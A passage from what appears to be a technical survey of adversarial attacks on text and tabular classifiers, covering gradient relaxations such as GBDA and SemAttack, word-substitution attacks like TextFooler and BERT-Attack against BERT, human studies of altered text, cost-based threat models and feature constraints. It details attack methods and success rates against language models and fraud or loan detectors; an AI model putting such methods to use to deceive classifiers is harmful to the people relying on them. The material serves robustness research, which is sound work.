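GBDA keeps one coefficient for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about 600,000 coefficients. At each position, the original token's coefficient starts at 12 or 15 and all others start at 0, so the original token starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%.

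The attack then takes 100 gradient steps, each averaged over ten Gumbel-softmax samples. Besides the adversarial loss, the objective uses a language model to penalize improbable sequences of tokens and BERTScore, which compares the contextual embeddings of two texts, to penalize changes in meaning. Both accept blends of tokens, so gradients can pass through them. Finally, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one the model misclassifies.

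On AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. (The paper's results table gives the starting accuracy as 95.1%.) Guo and colleagues relied only on the penalties, without setting a minimum similarity or a limit on the number of changed tokens. The altered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, measured afterwards with a separate sentence encoder. BERT-Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 10.6%, with an average similarity of 0.63.

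The similarity scores don't show that the original labels stayed correct. One printed example of a successful attack comes from a task in which the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria, and the second says that "there is no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the model stopped reporting a contradiction, probably correctly.

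GBDA has a second, smaller gap, between tokens and written text. It might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokenizer could split that word into "juic" and "y" when it reads the text. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid an attack. Their accuracy figures already account for it.

### A free vector for each token

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) moves each token's embedding freely instead of using probabilities. The loss combines the length of the move with Carlini and Wagner's function for causing a wrong label. In each of up to 100 rounds, SemAttack takes a gradient step and then replaces each token with the allowed candidate whose embedding is nearest to the moved vector. The roughly 12 candidates per token are plausible typos, WordNet synonyms, and words that BERT represents similarly in context.

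The earlier example with "good" shows why short steps can help. HotFlip's estimate was highest for "decent", although "fine" raised the loss more. Suppose the attacker instead starts a free vector at "good", (1.0, 0.5), and recomputes the gradient at each step. With a step size of 0.05, the vector moves to (0.90, 0.55), (0.82, 0.59) and then (0.74, 0.63), which is nearer to "fine", at (0.6, 0.7), than to "good". If the search continues to the point where the loss is highest, "fine" is still the nearest word.

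Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a vector can fool a model without getting close to any other word's embedding. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a single optimized embedding disrupts a reasoning model but stops working once the attacker replaces it with real tokens. Those tokens were often farther from the embedding than the attack could tolerate. Adding random noise during the search, to find an embedding that would still work after larger changes, didn't solve the problem.

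SemAttack avoids some of this trouble by returning to real tokens after every step. Against a BERT classifier that rates Yelp reviews from one to five stars, it succeeded 97.6% of the time and changed 4.3% of the words, while HotFlip succeeded 71.5% of the time and changed 14.9%. When limited to WordNet synonyms, SemAttack still succeeded 84.6% of the time. HotFlip could choose from more words, so a larger choice of words doesn't explain SemAttack's better results.

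When the attacker couldn't read BERT's gradients, SemAttack's success rate fell to 67.5%. In this test, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the target, attacked the imitation and tried the resulting texts on the target. BERT-Attack, which queries the target directly, reached 95.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to BERT-Attack's longer lists of up to 48 candidates, which they say lead to larger changes in meaning. But human raters gave the two attacks' texts almost the same score for language quality, 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5, so I doubt this is the whole explanation.

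### A learned space for table records

Tables have no ready-made embeddings, and their columns mix numbers with categories. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) train a network $f$ to turn each record into a short vector, so that records with the same label tend to be close together. They add a small classifier on top of $f$ to form a surrogate model, which the attacker can differentiate even if the real target is a decision tree.

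The search changes the record and uses the learned space for gradients and distances:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss, and select the column with the largest slope that the attacker is able to change and hasn't selected yet.
2. Change all the selected columns so as to reduce the sum of an adversarial loss and $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2$, the distance the record moves in the learned space.
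3. Project every column back to a permitted value, such as a whole number or an existing category.
4. Repeat until the surrogate errs.

The penalty in the second step favours records that the network represents similarly to the original, even if a raw column has changed a lot. The projection handles each column separately, so the resulting record can have a birth year later than the year of death.

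Mathov and colleagues tested the attack on loan applications, intensive-care records and Airbnb listings. It fooled the surrogate on 94.4% to 99.8% of records and changed between 2.3 and 5.3 columns on average. Only 14% to 38% of the altered records also fooled a gradient-boosting model, a common tree-based classifier. Choosing columns by their importance to that model raised this to between 30% and 44%. The researchers didn't compare their attack with a direct search on the tree model, so these figures don't show whether using the learned space improved on a direct search.

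*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* uses a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses a record into a short vector and a decoder network that turns the vector back into a record. The attack changes this vector directly and then decodes it. For each categorical column, the decoder outputs a probability for every category, and the attack picks the most likely one.

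The autoencoder's reconstruction may differ from the original record even before the attack changes anything. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, the autoencoder reconstructed 74% of categorical values correctly, so about three of the 11 categorical columns would change in a typical record without any perturbation. The attack succeeded on 9.4% of these records against a plain neural network, compared with 89.5% for projected gradient descent applied directly to the columns.

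On the larger Adult dataset, projected gradient descent succeeded 95.8% of the time and the autoencoder 51.0%, but 78.2% of the records from projected gradient descent were statistical outliers, compared with 16.5% from the autoencoder. The outlier test used the autoencoder's vectors, which may favour attacks that search among those vectors. The autoencoder had the higher success rate on electricity prices, a dataset with seven numerical columns and one categorical column, at 80.2% compared with 62.6%.

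The number of changed columns was harder to relax. The study replaced this count, the ℓ0 distance, with a smooth approximation and added it to the loss as a penalty. Even with the penalty at its strongest setting, the attack on the Adult dataset changed 4.88 of the 12 columns on average, slightly more than the 4.66 it changed without the penalty.

### Relaxation against direct search

A relaxation is most useful when each position has many possible values, because greedy search has to try them one at a time. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on three datasets in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*. Their attack also uses the Gumbel-softmax. Instead of the ℓ0 distance, it penalizes $-\ln \pi$ at each position, where $\pi$ is the probability of the original value, so the penalty rises as that value becomes less likely. An attack counts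 as successful only if a discrete sample stays within the ℓ0 budget.

The results below are for at most three changes, with the average running time in brackets. The network records have 20 features with 1,103 possible values each, the news items use an alphabet of 70 characters, and the gene fragments have 60 positions with five possible values.

| Attack | Network records | News items | Gene fragments |
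|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic attack | 88.4% (13.0 s) | 76.7% (19.2 s) | 86.1% (3.2 s) |
| Greedy, positions chosen by model runs | 79.4% (39.9 s) | 66.3% (15.5 s) | 78.2% (0.9 s) |
| Greedy, positions chosen by gradient | 70.8% (2.9 s) | 56.1% (0.5 s) | 70.3% (0.03 s) |
| All combinations at positions chosen by model runs | over 10 hours | 75.9% (356 s) | 86.6% (1.4 s) |

The probabilistic attack beat the better greedy method by 8 to 10 percentage points. It was also three times as fast on the network records, which allow about 22,000 single changes. On a gene fragment, which allows only 240, trying every combination at the chosen positions worked as well as the probabilistic attack and took less than half the time. When limited to five changes, the probabilistic attack led greedy search by 3.6 to 9.2 points.

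The greedy methods here are fairly weak baselines because they choose all their positions in advance. Xu and colleagues didn't test a greedy search that reconsiders every position after each change, or a beam search. Their own attack also tried each input several times, with different penalty settings and 100 samples for each.

Newer comparisons of text attacks often leave relaxations out. Singh and colleagues, for instance, compared their genetic search only with other methods that substitute real words. The malware study from 2025 does include both approaches. Its own attack, σ-binary, relaxes the number of changed features to

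$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is a small constant. A change much larger than $\sqrt{\sigma}$ counts as almost 1 and a much smaller one as almost 0. The attack also converts its result to real 0s and 1s throughout the search and keeps the best version that evades the detector. Mimicry, the comparison without gradients, makes a malicious app's features resemble those of harmless apps and queries the detector as it goes. The table gives success rates with no limit on the number of changes.

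| Attack | Ordinary network | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-binary | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |
| Carlini and Wagner, then ordered flips | 100% | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| Mimicry | 99.81% | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |

All three defences use adversarial training. Against each of them, mimicry, which searches without gradients, beat the relaxation that converted features back to binary values only at the end. σ-binary, which converted them throughout, beat both. Mimicry doesn't search over individual flips, so a good greedy or beam search might have come closer to σ-binary.

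An attacker without access to the target's gradients can optimize a relaxation on another model, but success then depends on how well the results transfer. Guo and colleagues optimized GBDA's distribution over texts on the language model GPT-2, then tried samples on the BERT classifier for AG News until one was misclassified. Accuracy fell to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, compared with 10.6% and 213 queries for BERT-Attack, and GBDA needed only the predicted label. It could draw up to 1,000 texts for each news item, which may be why it transferred better than SemAttack.

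GBDA can only replace tokens, because its table of coefficients has a fixed number of positions. An attacker who wants to insert or delete words still needs a direct search.

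## What counts as a small change in text and tables

A perturbation budget is meant to keep the correct answer the same. This works well for photographs but not for text or tables, where a change that is tiny by any simple count can alter the correct answer.

A budget can also rule out harmless changes. "This movie deserves a look" gives the same verdict as "The film is worth seeing", although nearly every word is different. A budget of one edit would rule out this paraphrase but allow an attacker to insert "not", which reverses the verdict.

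### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Most text attacks therefore restrict which words can replace which, and use a model to check that the new text still means the same. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced. It replaces words in order of importance, and the candidates for each word have to pass three filters:

1. They must be among the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler also sets a minimum cosine similarity, which is 0.7 in the paper and 0.5 in the version that later studies tested.
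2. They must have the same part of speech as the original word.
3. The altered sentence must stay close to the earlier one according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector.

If any remaining candidates make the classifier err, TextFooler picks the one among them with the highest sentence similarity. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

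*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to predict replacement words that fit a given position. The attack lets BERT see the original word, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks. It requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, compared with about 0.88 for TextFooler.

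Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Accuracy without attack | After TextFooler | Words changed | After BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 15.5% | 1.1% |

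Jin and colleagues also had two human judges label 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs, deciding for each pair whether one sentence follows from the other. Their labels matched those of the originals for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. Li and colleagues used three judges, whose accuracy fell from 91% on the original film reviews to 85% on the altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on sentence pairs.

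Sentence pairs are harder because the correct label often depends on one exact word. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence describes a kid in a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" doesn't. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely change whether the review is positive or negative. No fixed measure of distance between two words can account for this, because the effect of a replacement depends on the classifier's task.

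### What readers make of the altered texts

Later studies asked more people more pointed questions. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) collected ten crowdsourced ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. People saw the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older genetic attack averaged 2.70.

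Human ratings of similarity depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. Ratings of long texts are also noisy. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people gave pairs of identical film reviews an average similarity of only 4.13 out of 5, compared with 4.96 for pairs of identical news items.

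TextFooler also increased the number of grammatical errors in 50% of its texts, as counted by LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. When people replaced words to fool a classifier in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), they added errors to 34.7% of texts. But the automatic attacks made some errors that people almost never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

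The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, judged whether each was positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. The altered texts came from nine attacks.

| | Original texts | All altered texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
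|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the correct label | 88.8% | 71.9% | 85.9% | 71.1% | 55.4% |
| People suspected a computer | 21.4% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

BAE also takes its candidate words from BERT. When people labelled its altered reviews, they matched the original label 55.4% of the time, which is barely better than guessing between two labels. Many of the reviews therefore no longer had a clear correct label, so the classifier's answer couldn't clearly be wrong.

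Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words an attack had changed and how often people still gave the text its original label. People did find texts with more changed words less clear and more suspicious. The number of changed words, the ℓ0 distance, is therefore some guide to how odd a text looks, but apparently a poor guide to whether its label is still correct.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives a harsher estimate. Crowdworkers saw single replacements with a few surrounding words and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the meaning was the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's averaged above 5, the score for "somewhat agree".

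An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time. This falls to 5.8% for two words and 0.08% for five. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid, meaning that they preserve the meaning of the original text.

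The formula treats replacements as independent, which they aren't. More importantly, preserving the meaning is stricter than preserving the correct label. A review can lose the exact sense of three words and still be plainly negative. That probably explains why most of TextFooler's attacks can fail this test even though people label its altered reviews almost as accurately as the originals. People's labels are better evidence of whether a classifier made an error.

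Newer attacks still have the problem. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that see only the predicted label, and it measures similarity with the same Universal Sentence Encoder. Ten volunteers labelled reviews altered by five such attacks on BERT. On long film reviews, they gave the correct label 86.9% to 90.6% of the time for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth. On reviews of about 20 words, they did so only 62.8% to 70.4% of the time. Once an attack has replaced the most telling words in a short review, readers may have nothing else to judge it by.

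### Why the filters let bad replacements through

The lists of candidates contain very few synonyms to begin with. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked up the 30 best candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news items. In the embeddings that TextFooler uses, an average of 1.23 of the 30 were synonyms according to WordNet, and 0.22 were synonyms for the sense used in the text. BERT's predictions, made with the original word visible, included an average of 0.72 synonyms and 0.09 antonyms. WordNet is a strict standard because it doesn't list every acceptable replacement as a synonym.

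Many words have several senses, so a synonym taken straight from WordNet can still change the meaning of a sentence. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in "the agent recommends caution", but not in a review that recommends a film. In an attack that used WordNet, Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of 26,600 replacements matched the sense of the original word.

The sentence filter is supposed to catch these mistakes by measuring meaning, and Chiang and Lee tested whether it does. They replaced between one and ten words in each news item with synonyms, antonyms or random words, then measured the similarity to the original. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. Even after ten replacements with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the threshold at 0.85 or lower. Most sentence encoders never learned to distinguish sentences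 that share nearly all their words, and in practice the filter behaves much like a count of changed words.

The word filter is better at screening out antonyms than synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.98 at separating antonyms from synonyms in the right sense, but only 0.63 at separating wrong-sense synonyms from right-sense ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Hauser and colleagues noticed that TextFooler weakens its sentence filter further by comparing each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift. A cosine similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so if three replacements all turn the vector the same way, the final text could be 86 degrees from the original, a similarity of just 0.07. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, TextFooler's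 success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

Morris and colleagues instead raised the thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. The resulting thresholds were a similarity of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, measured with a different encoder. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error detected by LanguageTool.

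| Texts | Meaning preserved, original filters | Meaning preserved, tighter filters | Success, original filters | Success, tighter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

A better search didn't make up for the tighter filters. On the short film reviews, a genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time but needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's method. The word filter reduced success the most. Removing it raised the success rate to between 53% and 87% across five datasets, while removing the grammar check barely changed the rate.

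The grammar check also misses most errors of some kinds. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of about 1,000 correct news items, and LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item. They observed that the tightened attack often only changes the form of a word. One successful attack changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which made BERT classify a negative review as positive. The new wording is awkward, but the review is still clearly negative, so it's a better adversarial example than most of TextFooler's.

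The low success rates don't prove that BERT is robust, because thresholds this strict also reject many replacements that people accept, as Hauser and colleagues point out. The attacks also leave out paraphrases that change sentence structure. But the tighter filters do show that most of the 80% to 90% success rates of 2019 and 2020 depended on replacements that readers wouldn't accept as having the same meaning.

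### The problem of scale in tables

In a table, even the size of a numerical change depends on the units. If a loan applicant's income changes by 1,000 and their number of late payments changes by 1, the income change is numerically 1,000 times larger. If income is recorded in thousands, the same two changes are equal in size.

The usual remedy is to divide each change by the spread of its column, often the standard deviation. With spreads of 20,000 for income and 1 for late payments, the changes become 0.05 and 1, so the change in late payments is now 20 times as large as the change in income. This removes the effect of the units, but the result still depends on which measure of spread the attacker uses. If the attacker divides by the full range instead, a single applicant with an income of 5 million can reduce the scaled income change to 0.0002.

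Scaling also doesn't show whether a change matters. A column's spread measures how much applicants differ from each other, not how strongly the column is related to repayment, whether a clerk would notice the change, or how hard it would be for the applicant to make.

Counting the changed columns avoids the problem of scale because each change counts as 1, but it treats raising an income by 1,000 the same as raising it by 100,000. The count is most useful alongside another measure, for instance when a person will compare the record with supporting documents, since each changed entry gives that person another chance to notice the attack.

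LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues, tries to measure how closely people watch each column. As *TabAttackBench* describes it, the attack minimises a weighted distance

$$d(\delta) = \|\delta \odot v\|_p^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one, and $v_i$ is the size of the correlation between numerical column $i$ and the label. The idea is that an expert looks hardest at the columns that best predict the outcome. A column with a correlation of 0.05 can move ten times as far as one with a correlation of 0.5 for the same contribution to the distance.

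However, correlation is only a rough guide to which columns people pay attention to. A date of birth may be only weakly correlated with repayment, yet a clerk can check it against an identity card in seconds. A column can also matter a great deal but have no correlation with the label, if both very low and very high values are bad signs. The weights also apply only to numerical columns, so they can't be used to judge a change of category.

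Categories need their own distance measure because one-hot encoding places them all equally far apart. One option is to train a network on the table to learn a vector for each category, much as language models learn embeddings for words. Suppose the learned vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for "part-time", (1.2, 0.3) for "full-time" and (−0.9, 0.4) for "unemployed". The distance from part-time to full-time is then 0.22, and the distance from part-time to unemployed is 1.91, whereas one-hot encoding gives 1.41 for both.

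The meaning of these distances depends on what the network learned to predict. If it predicted repayment, two categories end up close together when their members repay at similar rates, so switching between them probably leaves the correct answer unchanged. This makes the distance closer than any of the others to what an adversarial example requires. But "student" and "retired" might also be close together, and a person reading the application would notice that switch at once. The network may also share the target model's mistakes, in which case the distance will be least reliable for the inputs that the target model gets wrong, which are the ones an attacker is looking for.

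### Cost instead of distance

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attacks on tables should be limited mainly by what they cost the attacker. Their example is a fraud detector that uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They ask whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Neither question has a clear answer, and the answers might not matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 transaction past the detector has succeeded, however visible the change from $200.

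They replace the distance with a cost $c(x, x')$ and give the attacker a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbf{1}[F(x') \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $x'$ must be a record the attacker can actually produce, and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier errs. The cost can apply to any type of column and add up across several. A change and its reverse can also have different costs, whereas an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. For example, closing a bank account is much easier than acquiring one with a ten-year history.

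The measures give considerably different results, as the table below shows for three changes to the loan application. It uses the embeddings above. The correlations, 0.4 for income and 0.3 for late payments, are invented, as are the prices of convincing false documents.

| Measure | Income up by 1,000 | One late payment fewer | Part-time to full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ℓ2 distance | 1,000 | 1 | 1.41 |
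| Divided by spread | 0.05 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Columns changed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread and correlation | 0.02 | 0.3 | no weight |
| Category embedding | – | – | 0.22 |
| Cost to the attacker | $50 | $400 | $150 |

Successful attacks also differ in value. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x')$$

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin $\tau$. If disguising a transaction costs $300, the attacker earns $1,700 on a $2,000 transaction but loses $100 on a $200 one. A fixed cost budget of $250 would rule out both attacks, including the profitable one. If the gain $g(x)$ doesn't depend on how the attacker disguises the transaction, the utility rule gives each record its own budget, $g(x) - \tau$.

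Kireev and colleagues report that training a model against attackers with the same budget for every record can make it less robust against attackers who spend more on the most valuable records. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked well against both kinds of attacker.

Early work on adversarial machine learning already modelled attackers as minimising their costs. Researchers largely replaced these costs with mathematical distances after the first results on images. Changes to an image have no obvious price, but the changes a fraudster makes often do.

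Kireev and colleagues replace distance with cost. They also drop the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, which changes what counts as an attack. This makes little difference for fraud, because a stolen card is still stolen whatever phone the thief uses. It can matter a lot for loans. An applicant who forges an employment contract is as likely to default as before, so approving the loan is an error. But an applicant who actually finds a job may have become a good risk, and approving the loan may be correct. The two applicants can submit identical records, so no distance between records can separate them. Cost can separate them only because forging a contract and finding a job take different amounts of money and effort.

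Defenders also have to estimate the attacker's costs. The estimate doesn't need to be exact, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. But overestimating the costs leaves the model vulnerable, and new tools can make forgery cheaper without the defender noticing.

### When people check the records

In many systems, a person also looks at the record, such as a loan officer reading an application or an analyst reviewing flagged payments. *TabAttackBench* treats imperceptibility as essential for this reason, arguing that changes to a table are easy to spot. It measures four properties: how close the altered record is to the original, how many columns change, how well the record still fits the distribution of the data, and how much the attack changes columns that normally vary little.

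Kireev and colleagues can meet this objection by reducing the attacker's gain to account for the chance of detection. If a $2,000 fraud has a 30% chance of detection, its expected gain is $1,400, or $1,100 after paying $300 for a disguise. Visibility then lowers the attacker's expected profit, and measures such as LowProFool's weights become ways to estimate the probability of detection. This seems the better approach, because visibility then matters a great deal where an expert reads every record but not at all in a fully automatic system. It does require knowing how often reviewers catch a given change, which none of these distances measures directly.

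*TabAttackBench* tests five white-box attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets, and finds that attacks tend to be stronger on either success or imperceptibility. This is partly because they optimise different things. The objective in projected gradient descent doesn't reward stopping early, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works.

How much this trade-off matters depends on the checks an altered record has to pass. On the Adult dataset, projected gradient descent succeeded almost twice as often as the autoencoder attack described earlier, but far more of its records were statistical outliers. Suppose a reviewer catches every outlier and nothing else, and outliers are equally common among successful and failed attacks. At the rates given earlier, about 21% of the projected gradient descent records would then get past both the model and the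 reviewer, compared with about 43% of the autoencoder records. The outlier test may have favoured the autoencoder, so the real gap could be smaller, but modest checking can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

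## Tabular records that must stay valid

A bank's software can automatically reject an application whose total debt differs from the sum of its parts, whatever the model would have predicted. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy), a benchmark for neural networks that classify tabular data, describes systems that quarantine such records. An attacker therefore has to both stay within the budget and satisfy the rules for valid records.

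### Four kinds of rule

A feature constraint is a rule on one or more features that every real record obeys. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. Immutability means that the attacker can't change a feature. Bounds set a feature's lowest and highest values. A type limits a feature to whole numbers, for instance, or to a list of categories. A relation links several features.

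A small loan application, with debts in thousands of euros, has all four:

| Column | Value | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 12 May 1985 | stays the same | immutable |
| Late payments | 2 | whole number, 0 or more | type, bound |
| Employment | part-time | part-time, full-time or unemployed | type |
| Mortgage debt | 60 | 0 or more | bound |
| Credit-card debt | 10 | 0 or more | bound |
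| Total debt | 70 | mortgage debt plus credit-card debt | relation |

Whether a feature is immutable depends on the attacker as well as the data. An application with a different date of birth is still valid, but it describes someone else. Some features can be changed in only one direction. In a dataset of botnet traffic (connections made by hijacked computers), for example, the attacker can raise the number of connections but not lower it.

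If $\Omega$ is the complete set of rules, the set of permitted perturbations becomes

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \text{ obeys } \Omega\}$$

The first three kinds of rule are easy to enforce because each applies to one column at a time. Dyrmishi and colleagues list the usual methods, which are leaving immutable columns unchanged, clipping values to their bounds and rounding them to a permitted value.

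Relations are harder, especially when they aren't simple sums. In a set of loans from the company Lending Club, the instalment $I$ follows from the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $n$:

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^n}{(1+R)^n - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. An attacker who changes the term to 60 months must also change the instalment to $222.44.

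### Valid rows and real objects

A row usually describes something outside the table, such as a web page or a computer program. If $\varphi$ is the procedure that turns an object $z$ into a row, then every row $\varphi(z)$ obeys the true rules. But a row can pass every written rule and still match no possible object, because the list of written rules is incomplete.

Even if a matching object exists, the attacker must be able to make it, and it must still serve the attacker's purpose. A phishing page that no longer collects passwords is useless to the attacker, even if the detector classifies its row as harmless.

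Some attacks avoid this problem by altering the object itself, for instance by editing a malicious program and then recomputing its features, so the resulting row is always valid. But *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) points out that such attacks need a new set of permitted edits for each application area, and that handling real objects takes more computation than handling rows. Most general-purpose attacks on tables therefore change the row directly and rely on the rules to keep it realistic.

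### An image attack on network records

In a test of AURORA, their robustness-testing tool, Silva and colleagues used an attack that ignores even the column types. They trained CatBoost, a model made of decision trees, to detect network intrusions from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The model was 99.74% accurate. They then attacked 1,000 records with HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images.

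Connection state is one-hot encoded across several columns, so each record should have exactly one non-zero entry among them. The 1,000 altered records should therefore have had 1,000 non-zero entries in these columns, but they had more than 8,000, with values as high as 247,739. The attack probably assumed one range for all features. That works for pixels, but here the range also had to cover byte counts, so a column meant for 0 or 1 could take a value in the hundreds of thousands.

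The attack changed 81.8% of the model's answers, a strong result if validity is ignored. When Silva and colleagues corrected the types at the end, by rounding the byte count and keeping only the highest value in each group of one-hot columns, the attack changed 42.9%. A2PM, which uses information about how the data are distributed, changed 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds instead of more than three minutes.

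AURORA reduces an attack's score when its records are invalid or far from the originals, which cuts the 81.8% to 0.12%. It also rates each model's robustness from 0 to 100. CatBoost scored 73, or "robust", against the most effective of the unmodified image attacks but 13 against the most effective attacks that respected the column types, so testing with unsuitable attacks can make a weak model look safe.

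AURORA checks types but not relations between columns, so some of the records it accepts may still be impossible.

### Penalty, repair and projection

The three debts in the loan application are enough to compare the main ways of enforcing a relation. Write $m$ for mortgage debt, $c$ for credit-card debt and $t$ for the total, and suppose that the bank's model rejects an application when this risk score is above zero:

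$$s = 0.10\,t + 0.02\,m - 0.04\,c - 7.4$$

The original application scores 0.40. The attacker wants an approval and may change each amount by at most 4.

A model can easily learn a negative weight for credit-card debt, odd as it looks. On every real record $t = m + c$, so the score equals $0.12\,m + 0.06\,c - 7.4$. Many other sets of weights would give exactly the same scores on real records, so they would fit the training data equally well.

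The gradient follows the model's learned weights, so the attack lowers the total and the mortgage but raises the credit-card debt. Changing each value as far as the budget allows gives two debts of 56 and 14 and a stated total of 66. The model would approve this application, even though the two debts add up to 70.

**Penalty.** Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), from the 2021 paper by Simonetto and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss that the attack maximizes. The penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation:

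| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| $a$ must be one of several values | distance to the nearest of them |
| two rules must both hold | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller penalty |

For the debts, the penalty is $|m+c-t|$. Suppose the attack moves every amount by 1 at each step. The first step gives 59, 11 and 69, which breaks the rule by 1. The penalty's slopes are now much larger than the model's weights, so the second step lowers both debts and raises the total, giving 58, 10 and 70. That breaks the rule by 2 in the other direction. The third step returns to 59, 11 and 69, so the attack alternates between two invalid records. Smaller steps would shrink the violation, but the record might never satisfy the equation exactly.

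Some penalties also have several local minima. For example, a URL that contains "http" must contain a slash, so a valid URL has either no "http" or at least one slash. The penalty is the smaller of two numbers, one for each condition, and the search can get stuck trying to satisfy the wrong condition. CPGD leaves such penalties out of the gradient and corrects the affected columns directly.

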